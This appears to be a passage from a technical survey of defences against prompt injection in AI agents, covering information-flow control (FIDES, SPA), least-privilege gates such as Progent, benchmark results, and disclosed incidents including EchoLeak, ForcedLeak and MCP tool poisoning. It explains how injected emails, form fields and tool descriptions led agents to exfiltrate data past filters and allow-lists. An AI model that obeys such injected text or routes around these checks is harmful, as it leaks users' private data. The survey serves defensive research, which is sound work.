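A Microsoft article, *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, advises designers to assume that an injection or a model's mistake can cause anything that a user's prompt can. Information-flow control limits the damage by labelling data and restricting where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a system called FIDES. The FIDES planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program first. As the FIDES planner works, code tracks what it has read.

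Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, public (L) or secret (H). When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

(*i*₁, *c*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *c*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂), where T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H.

Combining a trusted public request with an untrusted secret email produces an untrusted secret result. Confidentiality labels can also list who may read a document. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

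FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. A call with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, must come from a trusted context and have trusted arguments. Information can leave through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is allowed to see the information.

Under these rules alone, reading a single email would make an ordinary agent's context untrusted and block every later transfer. FIDES therefore hides data in a variable whenever reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner might see an email's date but only variable names for its subject and body. It can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, and a policy can set different requirements for each of the tool's arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to come from a web search.

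Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle this in four steps:

1. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no to the question of whether there is a meeting request.
2. The planner reads that answer.
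3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, which carries one bit of information, but reject free text. An attacker can still make the agent create an event by requesting a meeting, and can choose its date and participants. The user has allowed this by asking the agent to act on such requests. However, the attacker cannot turn the answer into an instruction to send money.

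### FIDES on AgentDojo

The researchers compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, both built on GPT-4o, with and without the policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and the number of successful injections in a separate test. The injection count excludes cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
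|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, averaged over the four environments. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points. But a company deciding whether to protect its agent would compare FIDES with an unprotected agent. In that comparison, task completion on GPT-4o fell from about 84 to 50 per cent. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3 per cent with o1, but that is with the policies off, when attacks can succeed.

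The zero in the last column depends partly on the test setup. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly, whereas a developer protecting a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies under AgentDojo's own scoring, but the researchers discounted attacks that only altered text or led to actions the policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

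In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change his password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates, which were labeled as trusted, and hid the descriptions. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The amounts should not have been labeled as trusted, because anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. A stranger might therefore be able to trigger the password change without injecting any text.

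Most of FIDES's failures were by design. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The same rule would block a payment that a manager had genuinely approved by email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to isolation.

The researchers classified about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with only 5 per cent of the workspace tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks. Such tasks make up about a fifth of AgentDojo. An agent whose work resembled the banking tasks would therefore lose more than the average across the benchmark. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' objection that existing benchmarks favour defences that isolate the planner. The yes-or-no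 answers might let the agent complete some of these tasks, but the researchers left them out of the tested version because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

### Six patterns and their weak points

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably secure with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to follow this rule and work through ten applications to show where each one helps.

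| Pattern | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Developers must foresee every useful request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any data | The data can still change what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself put in the wrong category |
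| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | The quarantined model can still write what the attacker wants |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | An injection can alter the text that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt still influences the action that comes before the reply |

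Context minimisation defends against a hostile user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system translates the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message, so the model that presents the offers never receives the argument for a discount.

A fixed list of tools can still leave an attacker considerable freedom. In one case study, an assistant that organises files on a computer might commit to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An instruction injected into a file could make the assistant use them to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. A safer version gives each file to a separate quarantined model that can return only a category, so a malicious file can affect its own classification but not what happens to the others. This works for sorting tax documents, but some tasks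 are harder to divide up.

The email assistant is an example of how a safe plan can still produce dangerous text. Suppose the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, based on other recent messages. The quarantined model that writes the draft has no tools, but it can access the private information it needs. Hidden text in the attacker's email could make the model encode some of that information in invisible characters, so even a careful user who reviewed the draft might see nothing wrong. The draft could also contain an injection aimed at a colleague's assistant.

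Text that goes only to the user can also do harm. An injection could produce an empty summary of an urgent email, and the user might never open the original. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues note that a developer can apply the policies to replies as well. Labels would show that a summary came from an untrusted email, but not whether it is accurate.

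### Agents that remember earlier requests

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, consider what happens when an agent keeps information from one request to the next. On Monday, a user asks his agent to read an invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an injected instruction. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction can change Tuesday's plan. If the planner passes on the account number without reading the invoice, the money still goes to the attacker.

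SPA plans each request fully before any tool runs. Its planning language has only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, choose between branches, and repeat steps for each item in a list. These are simple enough for ordinary code to trace every value through the plan and check its labels in advance. A step inside a branch also takes on the labels of the branch's condition, so an untrusted email cannot determine whether a payment takes place, even if the amount and account come from the user.

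If the check fails, SPA ends the task and does not let the planner try again, because the planner could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. In text for the user, SPA replaces only the forbidden parts with a mark and displays the rest.

After each task, SPA stores the results with their labels. A later planner sees a description of each stored item, such as its format and purpose, but not the item itself. On Tuesday, the planner can tell that a stored item holds the Acme invoice details and include it in the plan. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number keeps its untrusted label, so the payment tool's policy can reject it.

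Girrens and Wang tested SPA on all of AgentDojo's tasks and 949 attack cases with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. To test memory, they also split every task into a series of two to five requests. The table gives percentages.

| Version of SPA | Single requests: tasks completed | Single requests: attack success | Series: tasks completed | Series: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 53.0 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0.3 |
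| Plan first, with label checks | 29.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 0.2 |
| No label checks, planner sees stored values | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9 | 0.6 |

Planning first stopped nearly all the attacks on single requests without labels. Only four succeeded, all during the same banking task. According to Costa and colleagues, the agent in that task has to schedule a payment from instructions in a file. The label checks stopped those four as well, but reduced the share of completed tasks from 53 to 29 per cent. The checker ended about half of all runs by rejecting the plan, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

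AgentDojo is a limited test of the labels, whose drawbacks seem to outweigh their benefits on these figures alone. Its injections mostly try to make the agent do something extra, which a fixed plan already prevents. Labels matter more against an attacker who leaves the plan alone and changes a value. In tests by Choi and colleagues, forged data often succeeded in this way against IsolateGPT, which also plans first. A benchmark with more such attacks would assess the labels more fairly.

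The results for memory are less conclusive. When an earlier request had stored the necessary item, later plans retrieved it 95.4 per cent of the time without label checks and 89.9 per cent with them, so hiding the contents rarely prevented the planner from finding what it needed. Showing the planner the stored values raised the attack success rate only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Girrens and Wang attribute this small increase to a weak test, because AgentDojo's injections are not written to stay in memory and take effect later. At least two of the few successful attacks on the version with label checks were scoring errors, since SPA had already rejected the plan.

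SPA has another mode that hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, because a malicious tool's description could contain instructions. The planner describes the tools it needs, and another component searches for real tools that match. That component failed in about three quarters of runs. In this mode, the agent completed only 14.1 per cent of single requests, and only 6.7 per cent when label checks were added.

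Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool call, or by letting an explicit check raise a value's trust level. A payments agent could apply the second idea to Acme's account number. It could trust the number and make the payment if the number matched the supplier register, but the payment would stay blocked if the number came only from the invoice.

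### From research to products

In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers have to switch FIDES on, and Microsoft still calls it experimental. Once enabled, it hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default and sends them to a quarantined model. Developers can turn off the hiding and rely on the labels alone.

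Microsoft's example of the version without hiding is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains an injected instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The model may follow the instruction and open the file. But the file is private and the comment would be public, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, whether or not the model detects the attack.

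In this release, if a developer forgets to label a data source, the framework treats it as trusted and public by default. This is risky because an attacker's text from that source would then pass as if the developer had written it. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled everything. The company also admits that approval requests do not fully explain to users why the framework stopped a call.

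The release makes information-flow control available to ordinary developers, but it does not show that any widely used agent depends on it, and Microsoft gives no usage figures. Microsoft says, without data, that most agents in production still rely on a warning in the system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted items. It recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and can send email, spend money or change important files. It suggests leaving the labels out for agents whose worst failure is a wrong answer.

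## Tests of least privilege: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The harm an attacker can do with a hijacked agent depends on the agent's permissions. Designers who apply least privilege accept that some injections will succeed, so they try to give the agent few permissions that an attacker could misuse. The difficulty is to withhold permissions without also stopping the agent from doing its job.

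### Permissions for one task at a time

An administrator can set the permissions of ordinary software once, because its job stays the same. An agent may summarise emails in the morning and pay bills in the afternoon, so its permissions have to change with the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Designers can limit those actions in several ways:

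- Task permissions restrict the agent to the tools and values that the current request needs. While it summarises emails, it cannot send any.
- Short-lived credentials expire within minutes or work only once, like the single-use payment token in A-VIP, so a thief soon finds them useless.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or the network.
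- Human approval holds an action that nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer, until a person confirms it.

Permissions that depend only on an agent's role did little against attacks through tool outputs in Paul and Nandy's tests. Sandboxes give stronger protection, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users of Anthropic's coding agent can also turn off every permission prompt, which the company considers unsafe in most situations.

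### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an injection, because the injected text has to reach the model, the model has to be able to read the data, and the data has to be sent to the attacker. Removing any one capability prevents the theft even if the model follows every injected instruction.

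The outward channel is easy to overlook. An agent can leak stolen data by putting it in the web address of an image it loads or a link it gives the user to click. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such leaks in their own products by closing this channel. They cannot do the same for users who create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from several suppliers.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that pays an attacker's invoice loses money without revealing a secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last capability to include changing things. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

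- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The payments agent in the earlier example has all three, since it acts on orders derived from strangers' invoices, has access to the company's bank account and moves money.

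Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or have a person check any draft not addressed to a trusted recipient. Reading only messages from trusted senders is still risky, because a trusted sender can forward a stranger's email.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. It might start by browsing the web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally and gain access to internal systems. Any attacker's text it has read stays in the context window after the change, so the switch is safe only if the agent can never regain the ability to communicate externally and cannot damage the internal systems.

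Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers more than theft. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", even though an agent with no private data could still post malicious links on a public site. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design that satisfies it can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

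### How Progent checks a tool call

The Rule of Two classifies whole agents, which is too coarse to distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built an action gate that makes this distinction for each tool call. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. An invented rule for the payments agent might be:

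```
allow send_money
when { recipient in ["ACME-01", "BOLT-07"], amount ≤ 5000 }
```

Suppose an injection makes the agent call `send_money` with the recipient "EVIL-99" and the amount 4,800. Progent then checks the call in four steps:

1. It collects the rules for `send_money` and puts any that forbid calls ahead of those that allow them.
2. It inserts the call's values into each rule's conditions. Here the amount is within the limit, but the recipient is not on the list.
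3. It applies the first rule whose conditions all hold. An "allow" rule lets the call through, and a "forbid" rule blocks it.
4. If no rule applies, as in this case, it blocks the call.

By default, the agent receives a message explaining the refusal, with an instruction to continue the user's task. A rule can instead end the task or leave the decision to the user. The check doesn't use a language model, so the wording of the injection doesn't affect it. Developers can build Progent into an agent or run it as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools.

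### Who writes the policy

An organisation, a developer or a user can write fixed rules that take priority in every task. A language model writes the rest, based on the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. These rules allow only what the request seems to need.

Some requests do not reveal what they need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a to-do email. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result, which might contain an attack. If it decides that a change may be needed, it then reads the result and proposes a new policy. The example runs as follows:

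| What the agent has just read | Proposed change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The to-do email, which asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack | Add tools to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post there | Needed |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages to that name only | Not needed |
| A recent email with an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Add the tool to send email, if the injection has fooled the model | Needed |

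Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

so that it allows nothing the old policy did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

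### Results on fixed attacks

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling approval on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy kept throughout | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Policy updated, a careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

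The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On the Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the rate to zero.

The headline figure of 1.0 per cent comes from the setting that approved every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's check blocked nothing in that test, so the protection came from the policies GPT-4o wrote. The figure of zero depends on an ideal reviewer, who never grants unrestricted access to a sensitive tool and always rejects a malicious address.

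The researchers also left out two of AgentDojo's attack tasks, which try to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel to another. Progent cannot prevent such an attack, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. On another task, they corrected results by hand because AgentDojo counted blocked calls as successes. These choices are reasonable and openly stated, but they make the figure hard to compare with other results on AgentDojo.

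### Adaptive attacks on Progent

An attacker who knows about Progent can target the model that updates the policy. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, again with automatic approval. The first was an instruction to permit every tool, the second was an instruction to permit whatever the injected task required, and the third came from AgentVigil, an automated attack program. The attack success rate rose only slightly.

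Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's environments and ran everything three times. Their own hand-written attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

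| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The drop from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent supports the original finding that Progent stops ready-made injections. The 2.6 per cent is much weaker evidence that it withstands an attacker who adapts. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a standard one, since the attacker can always reuse the standard text. This adaptive attack did worse, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. If so, many of the attacks failed before Progent had anything to block.

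Banking was the exception, where the reported rates work out to four successes in 216 attempts with the standard attack and eight with the adaptive one. Narisetty and colleagues describe the increase as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 points it is larger than the deviation they report for either rate. With so few successes, it is hard to tell whether the adaptive attack is more effective. Repeating the same cases three times shows that the results are stable, but it adds no new tasks or attacks.

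Narisetty and colleagues also used a single attack template and, unlike Nasr and colleagues, did not search for better wording. They did not test an attack that uses only permitted tools, which they name as the next experiment. A small model may also be too weak to carry out an injected task that a stronger agent would complete.

In this test, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Part of the drop in completed tasks may come from the small model's poor policies, since GPT-4o's completion rate fell only slightly when it wrote its own policies.

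### When the task changes along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks that an agent cannot plan completely in advance. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attack cases. A task takes about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from. Outside content also contains instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying.

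The table gives percentages. The tasks completed are those without an attack.

| Agent's model | No defence: tasks completed | No defence: attack success | Progent: tasks completed | Progent: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 37.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 20.6 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

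With GPT-4o, Progent cut the number of completed tasks from 32 to 4. Li and colleagues found that the policy model had trouble choosing permissions from the larger set of tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. The low attack success rates are therefore less impressive than they look, because an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the attacker's text.

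CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models, and no attack on it succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to its fixed program, but that may be only part of the explanation. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, classifies 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, and a planner might have handled some of those. *AutoDojo* did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each environment.

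Progent's results also depend on its settings. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a later study of adaptive injections, tested Progent on AgentDyn with policy updates switched off, the default in the released software. In that mode, Progent cannot add a tool to the policy if the agent turns out to need it halfway through a task. Li and colleagues describe Progent as updating its policy during their test. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, so their scores may understate how well either system would do if a person could approve new steps.

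Meta's SecAlign model, which relies only on trained resistance, completed 55 per cent of the tasks, and 9 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues consider it the more practical choice. But the test used a standard injection, and the same model failed against the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues.

### Harm within the permitted actions

Permissions cannot prevent an attacker from misusing an action that the task requires. The hypothetical payment rule above would still let the agent overpay a real supplier, or pay one twice, because it checks only the recipient and amount in the current call.

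Progent also does not track where a value came from. If the policy allows any recipient, Progent treats an address from an attacker's email the same as one from the user's contacts. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding provenance labels to such a gate. However, a program with access only to tool calls and their results cannot detect how the model turned untrusted text into a particular argument.

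Labels can be wrong from the start if the user pastes hostile text, such as a stranger's email, into his request. Systems that trust the request will also trust the email. In Progent, the email would also reach the model that writes the initial policy, so an attacker could use it to request permissions before the agent had made any tool calls. The solver would not help, because it compares each policy with the previous one, and there is none before the first. Fixed rules written by the organisation would still apply.

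A policy written by a model may be wrong even without hostile text, and the checking code will still enforce it. If the policy is too narrow, the agent fails, as it did on AgentDyn. If it is too broad, the gate allows calls it should block. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people also make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

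### How carefully people approve

Many of these designs refer doubtful cases to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure from the company of 93 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates do not prove that users are careless.

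Testing whether people notice dangerous commands is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports a comparison in which testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline as the session went on.

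Anthropic uses its data to argue for auto mode, in which a classifier decides on routine commands and the user sees fewer prompts. The comparison is a good argument against frequent prompts, but it does not show that the classifier would catch 89 per cent of commands chosen by an attacker who had practised against it. Input classifiers that scored well on fixed attacks have done badly against such attackers.

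Hyrax reports that users reject the agent's plans 39 per cent of the time, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Another possible reason for the rejections is that plans give users more to disagree with. Either way, a designer has good reason to ask rarely and to show the details that matter. A prompt such as "Pay 4,800 euros to a new account that is not in the supplier register" gives the user something to check, unlike "Allow the payment tool?". Progent's low rate of approval requests should help, though nobody has measured how well real users judge them.

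### Why a limit on damage still helps

Least privilege is still useful despite these weaknesses, because it limits the loss when other defences fail. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of hijacking the payments agent, which can spend the 200,000 euros in the company's account. The expected loss is 20,000 euros. A better classifier that halves the attacker's chance reduces this to 10,000 euros. A limit of 5,000 euros a day, enforced by the bank tool, would instead reduce it to 500 euros if the company notices the theft within a day.

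The limit is even more valuable if the 10 per cent estimate is wrong. An attacker who adapts until he is certain to succeed would take 200,000 euros from the company that relies on the classifier and 5,000 from the one with the limit. Some products claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

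This approach works for money because a company can tolerate a small loss. Leaks of secrets are harder to limit, since one message may be enough to reveal a password or a customer's diagnosis. The designer has to keep such data away from the agent or block every route out, including any allow-listed address an attacker can use. The gate must also cover every tool. Progent's proxy cannot monitor tools built into the agent, so a hijacked agent could use those without any check.

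## Incidents and measurements from deployed agents

In 2025, security researchers extracted private data from two business assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, both times through an address that the vendor had allow-listed. Disclosed cases like these show which checks fail in released products and how vendors respond, but not how often attacks succeed. Most are researchers' demonstrations in which no customer lost anything.

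### An email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and putting relevant items in the model's context window. These items can include emails from strangers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that the security firm Aim Labs built and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question to which the email seems relevant, Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal documents, follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The image loads automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

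Four safeguards stood in the way:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Keep injections away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It recognised one way of writing a link but missed another valid one |
| Browser allow-list | Load images only from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain would fetch other addresses on request |
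| Source references | Tell the user which documents an answer used | The email told its reader not to refer to it |

The classifier failed as adaptive tests would predict. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the finders' own account, Ravia (2025) calls such an email inherently difficult to detect because its instructions could plausibly be meant for the employee. The link filter and the allow-list are ordinary code, so no wording can make them ignore their rules, but those rules had gaps. The filter recognized fewer link formats than the program that displayed the answer, and the allow-list approved a domain regardless of what an outsider could get its services to do.

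Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. The patches also reportedly let organisations keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts. Stripping links and images closes one gap in a filter, while excluding external communications removes exposure to untrusted content, one of the capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. However, exclusion also makes the assistant less useful to people such as salespeople, because it can't read their customers' email.

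Nasr and colleagues got past spotlighting, which marks external text, in nearly every scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is doubtful that similar tags could have blocked the attack, as Reddy and Gujral argue. Their proposal to control access by provenance looks stronger. Under rules like those of FIDES, Copilot's context would count as untrusted and secret once it held the email and the internal files. Code could then refuse to send anything outside, however the link was written. But the leak came from displaying an answer, so a developer would have to apply the policy to replies as well as tool calls.

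Ravia describes the flaw as an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. This is another case of the confused deputy. The category is useful for detection because it depends on the request in the text rather than its tone. A rule against such violations is harder to enforce, because employees often want an assistant to compare an outsider's email with internal documents, for example to check an offer against a budget. Aim Labs sells protection against these violations, so it had an interest in presenting them as a new class.

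INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the public vulnerability record, says that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total, but lists exploitation as "none". Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, although the theft took place only in a demonstration by researchers.

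### An address that changed hands

In September 2025 the security firm Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a web form for contact requests, and each request becomes a record in the company's customer database. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker writes instructions in the form's description field, and an employee later asks the agent to process the request. The agent does so, but also follows the attacker's instructions, which include looking up sensitive customer data and sending it out.

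The form's description field had a loose limit of about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). A tighter limit would have left attackers less room, though an injection may need only a sentence or two. A source check would not have helped, because the form is meant to let strangers write to the company.

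The remaining safeguard was a list of domains to which the system could send data. One domain still on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted addresses and re-securing the expired domain. These fixes control where data can go. As reported, neither prevents the agent from obeying instructions in a form, so the protection still depends on the list being correct.

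An article published by O'Reilly uses ForcedLeak to argue that companies put too much effort into stopping models from being fooled and too little into action gates. This is good advice, but ForcedLeak is an awkward example because its allow-list was itself a fixed policy enforced by code, and it correctly applied a rule that had become wrong. The browser allow-list in EchoLeak failed in a similar way, since the Teams domain was genuine but the rule didn't account for what that domain could fetch. Someone therefore needs to maintain the facts in an action gate's policy. For an allow-list, this means regularly checking who owns each domain and whether any service on it forwards requests elsewhere.

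The O'Reilly article also says production systems "started getting hit" in late 2025. Noma's attack worked against a real product, but it was a disclosure by researchers, and Infosecurity Magazine describes what attackers could have done with it.

### Tool descriptions as instructions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools that other people have written. On 1 April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned that a tool's developer could hide malicious instructions in the tool's description, a technique it called tool poisoning. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) says that tool poisoning could expose sensitive data or make a model take unauthorised actions. It names Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible.

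Unlike an injection in an email, the tool description in this attack is a genuine control message. A model has to follow a tool's description to use the tool, so training it to ignore instructions in outside data does little to stop this attack. A format check would accept the description because any text is valid. A signature wouldn't help because it would only prove that the author wrote the description, and the author is the attacker.

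The usual safeguard is to ask users to approve a tool when they install it, but Willison describes two ways around this. A tool that was harmless when approved can change a week later and redirect the user's secret keys to an attacker. When an agent is connected to tools from several suppliers, a malicious tool can also interfere with calls to a trusted one, even if the user checked the trusted tool carefully.

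Ten days after its warning, Invariant Labs released a scanner that looks for poisoned tool descriptions and for tools that change after approval (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Code can reliably detect a change by comparing the new description with the approved one, and the product can then ask for approval again. Finding malicious instructions in a tool's first version is harder because it requires judging what the text means, and input classifiers have done badly at this against attackers who reword their messages. Even with the scanner, the model still reads text written by an outsider as guidance on what to do.

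### A click that no user made

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was real. Another extension installed in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

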